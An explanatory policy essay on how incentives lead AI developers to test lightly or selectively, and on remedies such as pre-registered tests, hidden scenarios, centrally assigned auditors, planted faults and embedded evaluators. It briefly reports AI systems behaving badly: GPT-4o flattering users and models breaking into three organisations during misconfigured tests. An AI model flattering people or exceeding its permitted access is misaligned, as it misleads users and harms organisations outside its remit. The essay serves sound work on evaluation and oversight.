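### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

Requiring developers to publish their test results can discourage testing, because a developer that hasn't tested has nothing to publish. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a seller will decline to test only if disclosure is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect a silent seller of hiding a bad result, so sellers test and publish to avoid suspicion. A duty to disclose removes that suspicion, because a law-abiding seller that stays silent can't have tested.

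*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models a market where testing costs money and buyers can't tell whether a silent firm has hidden a bad result or never tested. A simplified example shows why a duty to disclose reduces testing. Suppose an AI agent is equally likely to be good or bad. It earns its supplier $10 million if buyers know it is good, $2 million if they know it is bad, and $6 million if they know that nobody has tested it.

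With a duty to disclose, a supplier that tests earns $10 million or $2 million with equal probability. The average is $6 million, the same as without a test, so no supplier would pay for one.

Without the duty, suppliers publish only good results. If 40 of 100 suppliers test, 20 publish a good result and 80 stay silent, 60 because they didn't test and 20 because their result was bad. Buyers who understand this will value a silent supplier's agent at (60 × $6 million + 20 × $2 million)/80 = $5 million. A supplier that tests earns $10 million if the result is good and $5 million if it is bad, an average of $7.5 million. That is $2.5 million more than it would earn without testing, so it would pay up to that amount for a test.

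In the full model, firms still gain something from testing under mandatory disclosure because they can adjust their prices to the result, but they gain less than under voluntary disclosure. Either regime can be better for society, because mandatory disclosure makes better use of existing results while voluntary disclosure leads firms to produce more of them. The difference between the regimes disappears if firms must compensate customers for all harm, because buyers then needn't worry about the risk.

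A regulator can avoid this problem by requiring developers to run the tests as well as report the results, if it knows which tests to require. Polinsky and Shavell give examples of how narrow such requirements can be. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for fire resistance but not toxic smoke.

According to *Test Design* (2019), simple pass/fail certificates tend to dominate when sellers choose the test themselves. A buyer who sees only "passed" can't tell a refund agent with no failures from one with four. The release rule can still be pass/fail, but the certificate should give the number of failures.

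### Evidence from other industries

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat offers the best evidence that auditors respond to who hires and pays them (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and about half of the 473 factories in the trial continued to do so. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

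Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't, and the factories reduced their pollution. The trial tested several changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

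Volkswagen's software could detect the emissions test because the official procedure followed a fixed driving sequence that the company knew in advance. In 2015, US regulators said the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers had discovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions during ordinary driving. One company's fraud doesn't show how common cheating is, but repeating the laboratory test more often would not have exposed it.

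### Evidence about AI developers

Selective submission is better documented than the other practices. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which users vote on the answers of two anonymous models. Even if all 27 variants had been equally good, the highest scorer would be expected to land about two standard deviations above the average by chance. The ranking's operators disputed parts of the analysis and said that it isn't unfair for one company to submit more models than another. Because the ranking measures which answers people prefer, the study shows selection for popularity rather than safety.

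The evidence for shortened safety testing comes mainly from the press. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to evaluate new models, compared with months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that it was confident in its methods. Both accounts may be right, because a computer can run 913 refund conversations in a day, but a person testing by hand still needs time to think of new attacks.

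Published research is a poor guide to how hard companies test their systems. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on safe development published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, of which nine were about safety evaluations. The count leaves out unpublished work, which probably includes most product testing.

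Developers also have reasons to find faults in their own systems. Delaney and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety helps a company attract customers and staff, that regulation can require safety work, and that some of this work makes products more useful. A company that expects to pay for harm its product causes also has reason to look for faults before release.

Some developers have accepted damage to their reputation or business. OpenAI published an account of how its checks had missed the flattery in GPT-4o, and it later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. These cases suggest that developers don't always hide bad news. But users had already noticed GPT-4o's flattery, and nobody outside the companies knows how many unfavourable results were never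 published.

AI developers may choose easy safety tests to pass. This is a reasonable inference from their incentives and from what happened in other industries, though no study has yet shown it. A certifier can guard against the practice without accusing any developer of it.

### Registering the tests in advance

A supplier can deposit a test plan with an outsider before testing starts. The plan names the system version, the number of runs and the release rule, and can also set a minimum testing period. The supplier later accounts for every planned run, including missing ones, so others can see if it stopped early or omitted a failed set.

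*Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator and the developer agree on the test plan while the model is still in training, before either has seen the final results.

Registration doesn't stop a supplier from testing privately first. At $27 a test, a supplier could try 50 sets of scenarios and register the one on which its agent did best. An outsider should therefore draw the scenarios only after the supplier has committed to a version. The register should also list every version submitted, since the supplier could otherwise enter 50 slightly different agents. An employee may still reveal an unregistered test, and *Certified Safe* recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers in the industry.

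### Letting an outsider choose or hide the scenarios

If an outsider chooses the scenarios, the supplier can't fill the test with easy ones. If the outsider also keeps them secret, the supplier can't train its agent on them. For the refund claim, the outsider could draw one set at random from real conversations and write a separate set of hard cases.

Keeping tests secret does not always help. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated an AI market with six developers, 13 benchmarks and 51 groups of customers, in which developers invest in the skills they think the benchmarks reward. When the benchmarks became private, scores on most of them matched customers' satisfaction more closely, but scores on a few matched it less closely because hiding the tests also changed which skills earned credit.

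The simulated developers also use each published score to learn what the hidden tests reward. Real developers could do the same, so an outsider would have to replace the scenarios regularly. Dave and colleagues set many of the simulation's features by hand and describe it as a source of hypotheses, not predictions. Their result is a reason to check that hidden tests resemble real use, but it gives little reason to publish the scenarios.

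### Assigning and paying auditors centrally

A central body could collect a fee from every supplier, assign each one an auditor at random, and have a second auditor repeat part of the work. Suppliers then couldn't look for a lenient auditor or threaten to replace a strict one. A legal duty to hire an auditor doesn't prevent this if the supplier still chooses and pays the auditor. Random assignment by a central body is the remedy with the strongest evidence, which comes from the Gujarat trial, though the trial didn't involve AI.

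Pollution is easier to check than an agent's behaviour. A second inspector can measure the same chimney's emissions again, but two evaluators may disagree about whether an agent's refund was justified. AI auditors also need the developer to give them access to the system, and there may be too few qualified auditors to assign them at random.

Dave and colleagues warn of conflicts of interest when developers pay their evaluators or buy other services from them. They report that in 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum proposed minimum conditions for independent evaluation, covering access to models, payment that depends on the outcome, and when evaluators should withdraw from a case.

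### Planting faults

An outsider can test the test suite by planting faults. Suppose the outsider makes 20 copies of the refund agent and gives each a different fault, such as ignoring the 30-day limit for gift cards or believing any customer who mentions a manager. The supplier then runs its scenarios on all 20 without knowing the faults. If the scenarios expose 12, their detection rate is 60%, whereas scenarios with only polite customers might expose three.

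With this measure, a hard scenario can raise the supplier's score, because it may catch a fault that easy ones miss. The measure also reveals weak effort, since a simulated customer who gives up after one refusal will miss any fault that appears only under pressure. The supplier shouldn't plant the faults itself, because it could choose ones that its scenarios are sure to find.

The detection rate also gives a rough estimate of how many faults remain. If the same scenarios found three faults in the real agent, the estimated total is 3/0.6 = 5, so two probably remain. With only 20 planted faults, the true detection rate could be from about 36% to 81%. The estimate is also probably too low, because it assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, and a fault invented quickly for a test is likely to be cruder than one that has gone unnoticed through months of development.

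### Giving credit for failures found and fixed

Most release rules count every failure against the developer. A certifier can change this by separating the search for faults from the final test. The developer searches as hard as it likes, and the certificate lists the failures the developer found, what it changed and how it checked the repairs. The final test uses new scenarios, so earlier failures don't count against the agent.

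Buyers have a reason to value a list of known failures, because a clean record may only mean that the tests were too easy. A supplier could also pay testers for each verified failure, which would give them a reason to run longer tests, such as arguing with the agent for twenty messages.

A supplier could also exploit this remedy by leaving trivial faults in an early version to find later, or by reporting one fault in ten wordings. An outsider should therefore confirm each failure, group those with the same cause and give more credit for serious ones. The credit should never offset a failure in the final test.

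### Placing evaluators inside the company

Outside auditors usually see what a developer submits. An evaluator working inside the company could also see the tests the developer abandons, repeats or cuts short. Williams and Scurrell cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing as a sign that continuous adversarial testing by outsiders is feasible, though they consider its published scope limited.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators embedded in AI companies. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to this step unilaterally and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match it. Both companies also signed the White House Accord, but its provision for outside auditors is not enforceable in court.

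The effectiveness of such evaluators would depend on the terms they work under. If they can read every test log but need the company's permission to publish, they can warn its managers but not its customers. If they see only final results, they can't tell whether the company ran the test once or ten times. And if the company can end their contract, they have much the same reason to be lenient as the auditors the Gujarat factories hired. The evaluators should therefore get their assignment and pay from someone other than the company they work in.
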